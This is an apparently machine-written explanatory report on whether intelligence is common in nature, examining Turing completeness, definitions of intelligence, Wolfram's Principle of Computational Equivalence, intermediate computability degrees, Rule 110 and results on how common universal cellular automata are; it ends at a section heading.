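# Is intelligence rare or common in nature, and what does Turing completeness imply about how easily minds arise?

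## Computation, universality and intelligence defined

A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given the right program and enough memory. Laptops have this property, and so do far simpler systems, including one whose entire rule fits on a single line. Life on Earth, however, suggests that such powers do not arise easily, since only one of the millions of species it has produced writes mathematics.

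Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, has inferred from the first fact that intelligence is common in nature. Others reply that minds are rare even though universal computation is easy to achieve, or that humans are the only species with universal computation. The disagreement is partly factual, but it also arises because the writers use "compute", "intelligent" and "rare" in different senses.

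### A Turing machine at work

In the 1930s logicians wanted to know whether a mechanical procedure could decide, for every statement in a standard system of logic, whether that statement has a proof, but nobody had exactly defined a mechanical procedure. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) defined one by imagining a machine that does what a person does when calculating on paper. The machine has a finite number of internal states and an unlimited tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol. At each step it follows a finite table of rules that specifies, based on the current state and the symbol under the machine's head, what to write, which way to move, and which state comes next.

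One of Turing's first examples prints 0 and 1 alternately forever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives a version with two states. In state 1 the machine writes 0, moves right and goes into state 2; in state 2 it writes 1, moves right and goes back into state 1. From a blank tape it runs like this:

| Step | State | Action | Tape afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | write 0, move right | 0 |
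| 2 | 2 | write 1, move right | 01 |
| 3 | 1 | write 0, move right | 010 |
| 4 | 2 | write 1, move right | 0101 |

Two more working states are enough for addition. The same encyclopedia entry represents a number n as a row of n + 1 ones, so the sum 3 + 4 begins as four 1s, a 0, and five 1s. State 1 erases the leftmost 1. State 2 moves right to the 0 in the gap and changes it to a 1. State 3 returns to the left end, and state 4 erases one more 1 and stops. This leaves an unbroken row of eight 1s, which represents 7. The rules contain nothing about numbers, so the marks represent a sum only under an encoding, a convention for reading them. Later, when the system is a rock or a storm, much will depend on who supplies the encoding.

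### One machine for every job

The adding machine can only add. Turing got around this limit by encoding a machine's rule table as a string of symbols, which another machine could hold on its tape. His original 0101 machine, which has four states, is encoded as the whole number 31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317.

A universal machine stores the rule table of a machine T on one stretch of tape and a record of T's condition (its tape, state and head position) on another. It searches the stored rules for the one that matches T's current state and symbol, applies that rule to update the record, and repeats. This loop is the same for every T, so the same hardware can perform a different computation when the string on the tape is changed.

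Ordinary computers work on the same principle, keeping programs and data in one memory. Princeton University's course notes *5.3 Universality* compare the universal machine to an interpreter, which is software that executes another program step by step. Universal machines can be small. The one Marvin Minsky found in 1962 has seven states and four symbols, so its rule table has at most 28 entries.

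A system is *Turing complete*, or universal, if it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can, given a suitable starting state and unlimited memory. The starting state matters because it contains the program. Minsky's 28 entries don't include a program for playing chess or forecasting the weather, so his machine can do either only if someone or something puts the program on the tape.

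### What no machine can do

Some problems cannot be solved by any Turing machine. The best known is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any machine and any input, whether the machine will eventually stop. Suppose a machine H could always decide this. Then we could use H to build a second machine, D, which takes the description of any machine and checks whether that machine stops when given its own description as input. D runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When D is given its own description, it must therefore stop if and only if it runs forever, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist. Turing's own proof concerned a closely related problem, whether a machine will go on printing digits forever. Because the halting problem is unsolvable, even someone who knows every rule of a universal system has no general method for predicting what it will eventually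 do.

The Church-Turing thesis, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, holds that a Turing machine can compute anything that an effective method can. If the thesis is right, no effective method can solve the halting problem, because no Turing machine can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* describes an effective method as a finite list of exact instructions that a person could follow with pencil and paper, without insight or ingenuity, to reach the result in a finite number of steps. Nobody can strictly prove the thesis, because the idea of an effective method is informal, but the evidence for it is good. Church, Turing and others defined computability in very different ways, and all their definitions picked out exactly the same functions.

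The thesis is about what a human clerk could do by rote, though people often take it to show more. Princeton University's notes state a broader version, on which Turing machines can simulate every process in the universe that anyone could harness, and treat it as a claim that a counterexample could refute. Neither version implies that thinking is computation, because even the broader one would imply only that a computer could simulate a brain, as it can a thunderstorm. The philosopher Jack Copeland calls the mistake of inferring otherwise the Church-Turing fallacy. Specialists make it too. *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?* describes its writer's astonishment at finding the fallacy in their own published encyclopedia entry on artificial intelligence.

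### The trouble with finite memory

Strictly speaking, no laptop is Turing complete. Its memory is limited, unlike a Turing machine's endless tape, so it is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states. A textbook excerpt from O'Reilly puts that number at more than 2^1,000,000,000 for a computer with one gigabyte of memory. Because the number is finite, one could in principle settle whether such a machine halts by running it until it either stopped or repeated an earlier state, though in practice this could take longer than anyone could wait.

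Brains also appear to have finite memory. Princeton University's notes give the Bekenstein bound, a limit from black-hole physics on how much information a region of given size and energy can hold. For a one-kilogram sphere with a radius of ten centimetres, about the size of a brain, the bound is roughly 2.6 × 10^42 bits. Real brains surely store far less. If the bound holds, a brain has finitely many distinguishable states, so a person is also a finite automaton, at least without external memory that can be extended as needed, such as pencil and paper.

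The usual solution, which this report adopts, is to apply "Turing complete" to a system's rules and idealise its memory as unlimited. The course notes call the Turing machine "a model of computing, not of computers." A program that adds numbers of any length is still correct when a particular machine runs out of memory. Calling a puddle or a gas universal therefore describes only what its laws would permit with unlimited space and a carefully arranged starting state, and the actual puddle may never compute anything of note.

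### Cellular automata

Much of the argument about universality in nature concerns cellular automata, which resemble physical matter more closely than a tape and a moving head do. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, all updated together, step after step, by one fixed rule that looks only at neighbouring cells. In the simplest interesting kind the cells form a row and each holds 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends on three cells: its left neighbour, itself and its right neighbour. Three cells can form eight patterns, so a complete rule is a list of eight answers:

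| Left, self, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the middle cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Starting from a single 1 in a row of 0s, this table produces 11, then 111, then 1101, then 11111, with the pattern growing to the left. Each of the eight answers can be 0 or 1, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules of this kind. The one in the table is Rule 110, which is Turing complete. The table's bottom row is the one-line rule mentioned at the start.

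### Three senses of intelligence

The weakest sense of "intelligence" in this debate is *computational sophistication*, meaning behaviour as complex as that of a universal computer. It requires no goal and no learning. *Problem-solving* means reaching a goal by varied means and more efficiently than blind search, so it can be measured by search efficiency. *General intelligence*, the strongest sense, means learning to reach many kinds of goal in many environments, including unfamiliar ones. "Mind" here means a system with general intelligence, whether or not it is conscious.

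Two attempts to make general intelligence exact are worth having in full. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a measure that would apply to people, dogs, robots and programs alike. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, imagine an agent π that sends actions to an environment μ and gets back observations and rewards. Its score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each additional bit halves the environment's weight. In plain words, an agent is intelligent to the extent that it does well across all computable situations, with simple situations counting most.

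The definition needs weights because nobody can average evenly over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter justify their weights by Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits. For example, people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial that fits those numbers equally well gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the breadth of the definition but rejects this justification. The objection has some merit, since other weights can rank agents differently, and the short programs that the formula favours may not resemble the environments where animals live.

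The ranking is sensible for simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores near the bottom. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it can do only one thing, and Legg and Hutter place it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. They don't commit to a ranking for humans. So much of the brain is specialised for human senses that a person might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because K is uncomputable.

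François Chollet raises a different objection, that a system with enough practice data or built-in knowledge can become excellent at a task without being at all adaptable. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience, and how far the tasks differ from what it has already encountered. He calls skill "merely the output of the process of intelligence." The idea is older than computers, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) traces it to the psychologist H. Woodrow's phrase "the capacity to acquire capacity".

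The two definitions can give different results for the same system. If designers had built in good responses to a great many environments, the system would score well on Legg and Hutter's formula and poorly on Chollet's, which discounts built-in abilities. Chollet's definition is harder to game, but he tests for intelligence with ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles meant to be easy for people and resistant to memorisation, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that such a test may measure aptitude for that class of puzzle instead. Most importantly for this report, under either definition a system gets no credit for being able to run any program until it does something with that ability.

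Five familiar things show how far apart the three senses are. Some of the entries are judgement calls.

| | Computational sophistication | Problem-solving | General intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Barely: one goal, one fixed response | No |
| Storm | Yes on Wolfram's view; unproven | No: it has no goal | No |
| Slime mould | Probably | Yes, for a few goals such as reaching food | No, or very little |
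| Crow | Yes | Yes | To some degree |
| Person | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The storm's row illustrates most of the disagreement. Someone who means computational sophistication by "intelligence" can call the weather intelligent, and someone who means general intelligence will find that absurd, even if they agree on every fact about storms. The crow's entry is hedged because generality comes in degrees, as *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) observes of Chollet's definition. Defining intelligence as problem-solving is difficult because somebody has to specify the goal. Legg and Hutter remark that if survival or number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

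The table doesn't show whether any of the five is conscious. All three senses concern what a system does, whereas consciousness concerns whether there is anything it is like to be that system. The two may be connected. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* points out that several theories of what consciousness is for imply particular cognitive abilities. But that connection needs an argument, and a definition that assumed it would decide in advance whether an unconscious machine could be intelligent. This report therefore discusses consciousness only where an author brings it in.

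### Rare among what?

Calling something rare requires a reference class, meaning the set of things being counted, and the literature switches between at least four. Mathematicians may count rules, asking what share of all cellular automata or programs has some property as their size grows without limit. This share is called the property's density. Physicists may count physical systems, though the total depends on whether a cloud is one system or a trillion droplets. Biologists count species, and astronomers count planets.

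The answers can differ. Suppose every planet with life had ten million species, exactly one of which had general intelligence. Minds would then be very rare among species but present on every inhabited planet. If only one planet in a billion had life, minds would be rare among planets too. These figures would not show what share of cellular automata are universal, and a proof that nearly all of them are would not change the figures.

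## The argument that intelligence is everywhere because computation is

Wolfram bases his case for widespread intelligence on the Principle of Computational Equivalence, a claim about processes of every kind, from cellular automata to storms and brains. The principle is the subject of the last chapter of *A New Kind of Science* (2002), where he introduces it as "a bold hypothesis".

### What the principle claims

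Wolfram uses the word "computation" for any process that follows definite rules. Computers already handle numbers, text and images alike, so he sees no reason to reserve the word for particular materials. By this definition, a river computes its own course, with the laws of physics as its program. Wolfram's most general statement of the principle is that almost all processes "that are not obviously simple can be viewed as computations of equivalent sophistication."

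Part of this is the claim that no process can carry out a more sophisticated computation than a universal system can. Wolfram thinks physics could establish this with certainty. If someone found a fundamental theory of physics that a universal system could emulate, then nothing in the universe could carry out a more sophisticated computation than such a system. This would apply to brains too, because their computations are physical processes.

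Wolfram also makes the "much stronger" claim that almost every process reaches the ceiling unless it is obviously simple, such as one that only repeats itself or produces a nested pattern. In his view, there is in practice almost nothing between the obviously simple and the ceiling, rather than the many levels of sophistication one might expect, with thermostats near the bottom, cells higher up and brains at the top.

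Wolfram's evidence in 2002 was modest. Researchers had built many universal systems, but nearly all had complicated rules, often assembled from idealised computer parts. Among the 256 simplest cellular automata, he could point to Rule 110 and three others like it. He suspected that a fair fraction of the other simple rules would also turn out to be universal.

Even a proof of that would fall short of the full principle, because a universal rule may do nothing interesting without the right starting state. Wolfram holds that the starting state can be simple too, and that if the resulting behaviour does not look obviously simple, it will almost always amount to a computation of maximum sophistication. One of his examples is Rule 30, another of the 256, which produces a very irregular pattern. He strongly suspects that essentially any possible computation exists somewhere in that pattern, though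 he concedes that finding a particular one may be "quite impractical". He needs this claim about simple starting states to conclude that ordinary storms already compute something sophisticated, because universality alone would show only that a storm would do so if its air were suitably arranged.

Wolfram describes the principle as partly a law of nature, partly an abstract fact and partly a definition, and this mixture makes it hard to test. Nobody has said exactly what "obviously simple" means. A contributor to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics guessed, in *Mathematical results related to the heuristic Principle of Computational Equivalence*, that making the phrase precise was the main challenge. Without a precise meaning, a defender could dismiss any apparent counterexample by deciding that the process was obviously simple after all. Wolfram does accept that some part of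 the principle may prove invalid, and describes the book's discoveries as "limited versions" of it.

### Intelligence without evolution

People have usually assumed that sophisticated computation needs something as elaborate as a human being, or a machine that human beings designed. Wolfram argues that if simple systems can do it too, then intelligence "should in no way require billions of years of biological evolution to produce", and we should see it "all over the place". His example is the saying that the weather has a mind of its own, which in effect attributes something like intelligence to a moving fluid. His conclusion holds only "in as much as" intelligence is a matter of sophisticated computation.

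Wolfram anticipates the reply that true intelligence must involve something more, and he considers three candidates. They are close to the criteria that psychologists had used, which by Wolfram's account were at first learning and problem-solving and later adaptation to complex environments. Wolfram finds all three in things that nobody would call intelligent:

- **Learning and memory.** A fluid can carve a lasting pattern into a solid surface, and the pattern then affects how the fluid behaves.
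- **Adaptation to complex situations.** A fluid flowing around a complicated object minimises the energy it dissipates, so in a sense it has adapted to the object's shape.
- **Abstraction.** In any system that computes, one can view features of the computation as abstract representations of the input.

These examples succeed only because Wolfram sets each standard very low. The carved channel changes the later flow, but the river does not get better at any task. An animal that finds its usual path blocked may try another, whereas the fluid goes where the forces on it push it. Wolfram has shown that weak forms of learning and adaptation are common, but he has not shown this for the forms that matter to problem-solving or general intelligence, which involve reaching goals by varied means.

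Wolfram could answer that goals depend on who is looking. He observes that a system that generated the digits of π would seem to have a meaningful purpose only to somebody working within traditional mathematics. If purposes exist only in our descriptions, the river and the animal differ less than they seem to. But an experimenter can block an animal's path in twenty different ways and count how often it still reaches the food, and that count doesn't depend on how anyone describes the animal.

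Wolfram guesses that no general definition of true intelligence exists, and that any workable one will be tied to specific details of human beings. In his *Q&A about Future of Science and Technology* (2025), he still said that talking about alien intelligence requires an abstract definition that goes beyond the human case. His guess is a problem for the claim that intelligence is everywhere. If the ordinary word is tied to human details, then storms lack what most people mean by intelligence, and he has found computational sophistication throughout nature rather than intelligence in that sense.

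Wolfram seems fairly comfortable with this. In the Wolfram Institute's 2022 essay *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, he calls the weather an "alien intelligence" because we have no obvious way to attribute purposes to its computations. He imagines a spacecraft that probes a planet covered in swirling patterns, sees them change in response, and then gets a response from something on Earth too. Both responses are physical processes, and by the principle both are equally sophisticated, so he sees no abstract difference between them. But he mentions that a computer on Earth might run a program sent by the spacecraft and return the result. Nobody has shown that a storm would do that, and the spacecraft could easily test whether it does.

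### Wolfram's later view of observers

In a 2017 interview, reprinted in *Stephen Wolfram Q&A*, Wolfram saw no "bright line" between what brains do and the "merely computational". In *What Is Consciousness?*, Wolfram (2021) still equates intelligence with computational sophistication and calls it ubiquitous, but he no longer assumes that consciousness is more of the same. He describes consciousness as a "step down" from general computation, because it requires a system to integrate what is happening into one coherent thread of experience. Brains appear to do this by bringing sensory data together and attending to it in sequence. The atmosphere performs sophisticated computation in many places at once, but he finds nothing there that would define such a thread.

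The change came out of Wolfram's project to find a fundamental theory of physics, particularly its implications for quantum mechanics. It also relies on an idea he had held for years, *computational irreducibility*. A process is irreducible if there is no general shortcut for predicting it, so it has to be run step by step. Wolfram argues that even irreducible processes contain pockets where shortcuts work. Nobody can track every molecule in a gas, for example, but temperature and pressure are enough to predict a good deal about it. In *Observer Theory* (2023), he describes an observer as a part of a larger system that treats many different outside states as the same and has rich activity of its own inside. A piston that registers gas pressure meets the first condition, since countless arrangements of molecules push it equally hard. A mind, he adds, must do more information processing inside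 than it has information coming in. He suspects that the existence of observers is at some level inevitable, and he doesn't say that they are rare.

In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), Wolfram writes that brains reduce large amounts of sensory data to a small number of decisions by using shortcuts to "jump ahead" of events. He considers this distinctly weaker than general computation. A brain has a fixed number of neurons, and an adult's working memory holds perhaps five to seven items, which is one reason people generally can't "run code" in their heads.

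In 2002 Wolfram stressed that humans are computationally no more capable than very simple cellular automata. The later essay doesn't contradict this, but it makes the comparison much less informative about intelligence. Finding shortcuts that help make a decision is close to what this report calls problem-solving, and the Principle of Computational Equivalence doesn't imply that storms do it.

### The argument in five premises

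Wolfram doesn't lay out his reasoning as a numbered argument, but one can reconstruct it as follows:

1. Universality is common among systems with simple rules.
2. Many natural processes are such systems.
3. A universal system can carry out any computation, a brain's included.
4. Intelligence is nothing over and above sophisticated computation.

Therefore, intelligence is common in nature.

Some people want to conclude in addition that minds arise easily. For that they also need:

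5. Capable programs turn up readily in universal systems.

These premises call for different kinds of evidence. Premise 1 is a question for mathematics and premise 2 is one for physics, although premise 2 also depends on what counts as a physical process carrying out a computation. Premise 3 almost follows from the definition of universality, but it assumes that what a brain does is computable, which the Church-Turing thesis does not guarantee. Premise 4 is philosophical. Premise 5 is empirical, since researchers can search for capable programs and measure how long the search takes.

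The argument also has a gap between premises 1 and 2. Even if nine in ten simple rules were universal, natural processes might still belong mostly to the remaining tenth, because the laws of physics are not a random sample of simple rules. Wolfram needs to show either that natural systems are reasonably typical of systems with simple rules, or directly that particular physical systems, such as flowing fluids, are universal.

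A second difficulty is that a system able to run a brain's program need not be running it. Wolfram's claim about simple starting states partly addresses this, since it concerns what systems actually do. But two equally sophisticated computations can still have very different results, such as playing chess or only stirring the air.

Premise 5 matters if "intelligence" means general intelligence. Wolfram doesn't need it, because a storm is already intelligent under his definition. His remark about Rule 30 suggests that premise 5 could fail because every program might be present somewhere in the pattern but practically impossible to find.

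Hector Zenil's *Reprogramming Matter, Life, and Purpose* (2017) starts the argument from engineering. A dishwasher is a single-purpose machine, but a universal computer could reprogram it for another purpose, within the limits of its hardware. Zenil infers that, once a machine is universal, there is "nothing fundamental about general-purpose intelligence". As evidence, he cites deep learning, which means training large neural networks on data. In his view, it needed no fundamental breakthrough and flourished because data became available and computing became fast and cheap.

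If Zenil means that general intelligence requires no kind of machine beyond a universal computer, his view is plausible and fits premise 3. But his example gives little support to premise 5. Somebody has to write the dishwasher's new program, and deep learning finds its programs by searching for them with a great deal of data and computation. Zenil calls the nature of intelligence an open question, and he counts giving machines a purpose among the main challenges.

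### Problems of intermediate difficulty

Mathematicians make the more technical objection that logicians have known since the 1950s of infinitely many levels between the obviously simple and the maximally sophisticated, while the principle puts almost everything at one end or the other.

The levels concern yes-or-no problems. A problem is *semi-decidable* if some procedure stops whenever the answer is yes and runs forever whenever it is no. The halting problem is semi-decidable because one can run the machine and wait for it to stop. Problem A *reduces* to problem B if a program could solve A with the help of an oracle for B, an imaginary subroutine that correctly answers any question about B. Every semi-decidable problem reduces to the halting problem, because one can ask the oracle whether the procedure for that problem will stop. The halting problem is therefore the hardest semi-decidable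 problem, and predicting a universal system is equally hard. The logician Emil Post asked whether any semi-decidable problem is easier than the halting problem but still impossible for a computer to solve.

Richard Friedberg and Albert Muchnik independently proved in the mid-1950s that some sets a program can list are undecidable but still easier to decide than the halting problem. Their method builds two sets of whole numbers, A and B, by adding members step by step. It considers every program that tries to decide membership in one set by looking up answers in the other, and ensures that each program fails on at least one number. Later steps can undo the work of earlier ones, but each program needs only finitely many repairs. As a result, neither set can be decided using the other.

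A is therefore undecidable, because a decidable set reduces to every set. A is also strictly easier than the halting problem. B reduces to the halting problem, so if the halting problem reduced to A, then B would also reduce to A, which the construction rules out. Such problems have *intermediate degree*. Gerald Sacks later proved that whenever one semi-decidable problem is strictly harder than another, a third lies strictly between them in difficulty.

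Klaus Sutner, a computer scientist, brought these results to cellular automata. He asked whether one given pattern of cells will ever turn into another. For any semi-decidable degree, including the intermediate ones, Sutner (2002) constructed a one-dimensional cellular automaton for which this question has that degree. *CA and Intermediate Degrees* (Sutner, 2004) reports the same for reversible automata, in which each state determines the one before it. So some cellular automata are less complex, by this measure, than a universal system, even though no program can predict their future in general. Sutner also found that even an oracle for the halting problem would not be enough to sort automata into these classes.

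Wolfram's reply is, in effect, that such cases are contrived. In a note to his book, he describes the Friedberg-Muchnik construction and remarks that its rules are quite complicated. He also argues that the result depends on looking only at what counts as the system's output, since some components inside the system are "definitely universal". As a simpler example, suppose we replace every result of a universal computer with the original input. The machine is no longer universal judged by its output, but it still performs a universal computation internally.

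This reply has some support. Sutner calls it an "empirical 0/1-law" that every natural semi-decidable problem has turned out to be either decidable or as hard as the halting problem. The logician Harvey Friedman (2003), in *Wolfram and intermediate degrees*, pointed out that constructions like Friedberg and Muchnik's start from a numbered list of all programs, and that a different list would apparently yield a different degree, though he had never seen anyone investigate this. The halting problem, by contrast, is equally hard whichever standard list one uses.

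Sutner has also tried to make Wolfram's side of the dispute exact. *Computational Processes and Incompleteness* (2009) formally defines Wolfram's notion of a computational process in a way that allows for decidable, intermediate and complete cases. *Computational processes, observers and Turing incompleteness* (2011) adds a weak observer to the definition and shows that the standard version of the Friedberg-Muchnik argument is not enough to produce an intermediate process, though another argument might be. Sutner had earlier wondered, under the heading "A Wild Speculation", whether Rule 30 might be a natural intermediate case under a different notion of reduction.

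A few strange automata don't refute Wolfram, because he says "almost all". But they show that the principle cannot follow from the nature of computation alone, and that its truth depends on how often intermediate cases occur among the systems he has in mind. The reply that these cases are contrived is a reasonable guess about what nature contains, but it is far from a proof, since "contrived" is not a mathematical term. The argument about minds is less vulnerable than the principle, because premise 1 requires only that universality be common, however many levels lie below it.

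## How common universality is among simple rules

Premise 1 of the argument is that universality is common among systems with simple rules. Mathematicians have proved many times that a very simple rule can be universal. But proofs about what share of simple rules are universal cover only certain families of rules.

### How Rule 110 computes

Under Rule 110, a cell becomes 1 unless it and its right neighbour are both 0 or all three cells are 1. The name comes from the eight answers in the rule's table, 01101110, which is the number 110 in binary. Starting from a single 1, the fourth step gives 11111. The three inner cells now have 1s on both sides, so they turn to 0, while the end cells stay and a new 1 appears on the left:

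| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| 4 | 11111 |
| 5 | 110001 |
| 6 | 1110011 |
| 7 | 11010111 |
| 8 | 111111101 |

When the starting row is random, much of it soon settles into a background that repeats the 14-cell pattern 00010011011111. The background shifts four cells to the left at each step, so after seven steps it has moved 28 cells, twice the pattern's width, and looks the same again. Other patterns, called gliders, travel across the background and collide with one another.

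In 1984, Wolfram said that rules of this size were "too simple to support universal computation" (quoted in Martínez, Seck-Tuoh-Mora and Zenil, *Computation and Universality*, 2013). He later speculated that Rule 110 was an exception. His research assistant Matthew Cook proved that it was and published the proof in 2004.

Cook made the gliders imitate a *cyclic tag system*, which is universal but much simpler to run than a Turing machine. It holds a word made of 0s and 1s, and a fixed list of strings. At each step it removes the first symbol of the word. If that symbol was 1, it adds the current string from the list to the end of the word, and if it was 0, it adds nothing. It then moves to the next string, going back to the top of the list after the last. With the list 11, 01 and the starting word 10, the word becomes 011, then 11, then 111, then 1101.

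In Rule 110, stationary patterns in the middle of the row represent the word. Gliders arriving from the right carry the list of strings, over and over. When they reach the word, a collision destroys its leading symbol. The remains of the collision let the next string through if the symbol was 1 and absorb it if the symbol was 0. A string that gets through crosses the rest of the word and meets gliders coming from the left, which turn it into new stationary symbols at the far end.

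The emulation in Cook's proof was exponentially slow. Cook converted a Turing machine to a cyclic tag system by way of an older kind of tag system that stores numbers in unary, as rows of marks, so a tape with n symbols could need a word about 2^n symbols long. In 2006, Turlough Neary and Damien Woods removed this slowdown by finding a route that avoids the unary step. They proved that Rule 110 is P-complete (Ollinger 2009, *Intrinsically Universal Cellular Automata*). This means that predicting it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size.

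Cook's construction requires a starting row with infinitely many gliders at exact spacings, in one pattern that repeats forever to the left and another that repeats forever to the right.

### Small machines and accidental computers

Whether a starting row like Cook's is acceptable matters in the search for the smallest universal Turing machine. Zenil and Riedel (2016), in *Asymptotic Intrinsic Universality and Reprogrammability by Behavioural Emulation*, use the term *weakly universal* for machines that may start from a tape like this, instead of one that is blank apart from a finite input. A richer starting tape allows a smaller rule table:

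| Starting tape | States | Symbols | Entries in rule table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank apart from the input | 2 | 18 | 36 |
| Blank apart from the input | 15 | 2 | 30 |
| Blank apart from the input | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| Repeats forever on both sides | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Repeats forever on both sides | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Infinite and never repeats | 2 | 3 | 6 (disputed) |

Yurii Rogozhin found the machine with 18 symbols. Neary and Woods found the next four, and they designed the two weakly universal ones to simulate Rule 110. No machine with two states and two symbols is universal.

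In 2007 Wolfram offered $25,000 to anyone who could settle whether his candidate, the two-state, three-symbol machine, was universal. Zenil (2019), in *Compression is Comprehension*, recalls organising the competition with Todd Rowland. Alex Smith, an undergraduate at the University of Birmingham, won with a proof that needs an infinite starting tape with no repeating pattern. Vaughan Pratt of Stanford objected that the same reasoning would make a linear bounded automaton universal. Such an automaton has no memory beyond the length of its input, and mathematicians had long known that it is not universal. Smith replied that a linear bounded automaton would need someone to restart it repeatedly, whereas his machine carries on by itself. The disagreement is about how much of the computation a definition of universality should allow to be built into the starting tape.

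Some systems are universal although nobody designed them to be. In 2013 Stephen Dolan showed that mov, the instruction that copies data on Intel-type processors, is enough for universal computation when combined with a single jump back to the start of the program. For example, to test whether two numbers x and y are equal, a program can store 0 at memory address x, store 1 at address y, and then read address x. It finds 1 only if x and y are equal.

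The card game *Magic: The Gathering* is another case. In 2019, Alex Churchill, Stella Biderman and Austin Herrick described a legal position in which creatures represent the tape of Rogozhin's 18-symbol machine. The game's compulsory effects then run the machine without either player making any choices.

These examples show that the threshold for universality is very low, but they are a poor guide to how common universality is. People publish papers about the systems that turn out to be universal, and processors and card games already contain a good deal of memory and many conditional rules. Finding the share of rules that are universal requires defining a whole set of rules and counting the universal ones.

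### Theyssier's theorem

The best-known result of this kind concerns *captive* cellular automata, in which a cell may only take a state already present in its neighbourhood. If a cell and its neighbours are red, red and blue, the cell can become red or blue but not green. In *How Common Can Be Universality for Cellular Automata?* (2005), Theyssier proved that almost all captive automata with large enough neighbourhoods are intrinsically universal. This property is stronger than Turing completeness. An intrinsically universal automaton can directly simulate every other cellular automaton, using blocks of its own cells to represent single cells of the other.

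The proof is short. Suppose U is a universal captive rule with n states. Choose a captive rule at random from all those with m states and the same neighbourhood size, where m is much larger than n. Divide the m states into k separate blocks of n states each, ignoring any left over.

If every cell in a row starts in a state from the same block, all later states stay in that block because the rule is captive. Within the block, the rule therefore acts as an n-state captive rule. Each n-state captive rule is equally likely to appear there, so the block contains a copy of U with some probability λ, which is greater than 0 and doesn't depend on m.

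Different blocks use different entries in the rule table, so what happens in one block has no effect on the others. The probability that all k blocks lack a copy of U is therefore

(1 − λ)^k

If at least one block contains U, the whole rule is universal, because it runs U when started with states from that block only. So the share of rules that are not universal is at most (1 − λ)^k. As the number of states grows, so does k, and the bound tends to 0. With λ = 1/100, for example, 100 blocks would lower the bound to about 37%, and 1,000 blocks to about 0.004%.

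The real λ is far smaller than 1/100. In captive rules with two states and radius 5, each cell looks at itself and five cells on either side. These eleven cells can form 2^11 = 2,048 patterns. The all-0 and all-1 patterns each allow only one next state, and the other 2,046 allow two, so there are 2^2046 such rules. If one of them is the target, λ is about 10^−616. The bound would then guarantee that at least half of all captive rules are universal only when rules have roughly 10^616 states, far more than the about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

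Even that overestimates λ, because the universal rule that Theyssier constructs has more than two states. It uses 2n + 1 states and a neighbourhood of 15 cells to imitate an ordinary universal automaton with n states. The smallest intrinsically universal one-dimensional automaton with a nearest-neighbour rule that Ollinger lists has four states, so Theyssier's version would have nine. λ would then have more than a hundred trillion zeros after the decimal point. Theyssier notes that one can reduce the neighbourhood to 11 cells, but λ would still be extremely small.

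The bound may be far too pessimistic, since it counts only exact copies of one target and leaves out every other way of being universal. The theorem provides no evidence that universal rules are common among captive rules with ten states, though they might be. It describes what happens as rules grow more complicated without limit, whereas premise 1 is about simple rules.

Captive rules are also a negligible fraction of all cellular automata, and Theyssier shows that his method fails for the rest. In an unrestricted rule, a set of states is closed only if every neighbourhood made from those states produces one of them. With ten states and three-cell neighbourhoods, the chance that a given pair of states is closed is (2/10)^8, about one in 400,000. Theyssier proves that, as the number of states grows, almost no unrestricted rule has any closed set of states apart from single states and the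 full set. Universality could still be common among unrestricted rules, since a rule could simulate others using blocks of several cells, and Theyssier left that question open.

### Extending the theorem to more familiar rules

In *On Local Symmetries and Universality in Cellular Automata*, Boyer and Theyssier (2009) proved similar results for families of rules that researchers use. In a *totalistic* rule, a cell's next state depends only on the sum of the states in its neighbourhood. In an *outer-totalistic* rule, it depends on the cell's own state and the sum of its neighbours' states.

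The mathematician John Conway invented the Game of Life, which is outer-totalistic. Its cells lie on a square grid and are either alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. In 1982 Conway proved the game universal by building a register machine, a simple kind of computer, from gliders and other patterns. Martínez and colleagues also describe the working Turing machine that Paul Rendell built in the game in 2000.

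For these families, Boyer and Theyssier kept the number of states fixed and let the neighbourhood grow. Symmetry helps by shortening the rule table. With two states and an 11-cell neighbourhood, a totalistic rule needs only 12 entries, one for each possible sum, instead of 2,048. Boyer and Theyssier inserted padding between the cells that carry the simulation, using a different mixture of two special states each time. Each mixture uses its own table entries, so each gives the rule a separate chance of being universal. Larger neighbourhoods allow more mixtures, and the probability that all of them fail tends to 0, as it did with Theyssier's blocks.

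These theorems apply to one-dimensional automata. They cover the type of rule used in the Game of Life, but not its square grid. Boyer and Theyssier don't know what happens to totalistic rules when the neighbourhood stays fixed and the number of states grows, or to captive rules when the neighbourhood grows. For cellular automata as a whole, they have "no result (and no intuition)".

### The 256 simplest rules

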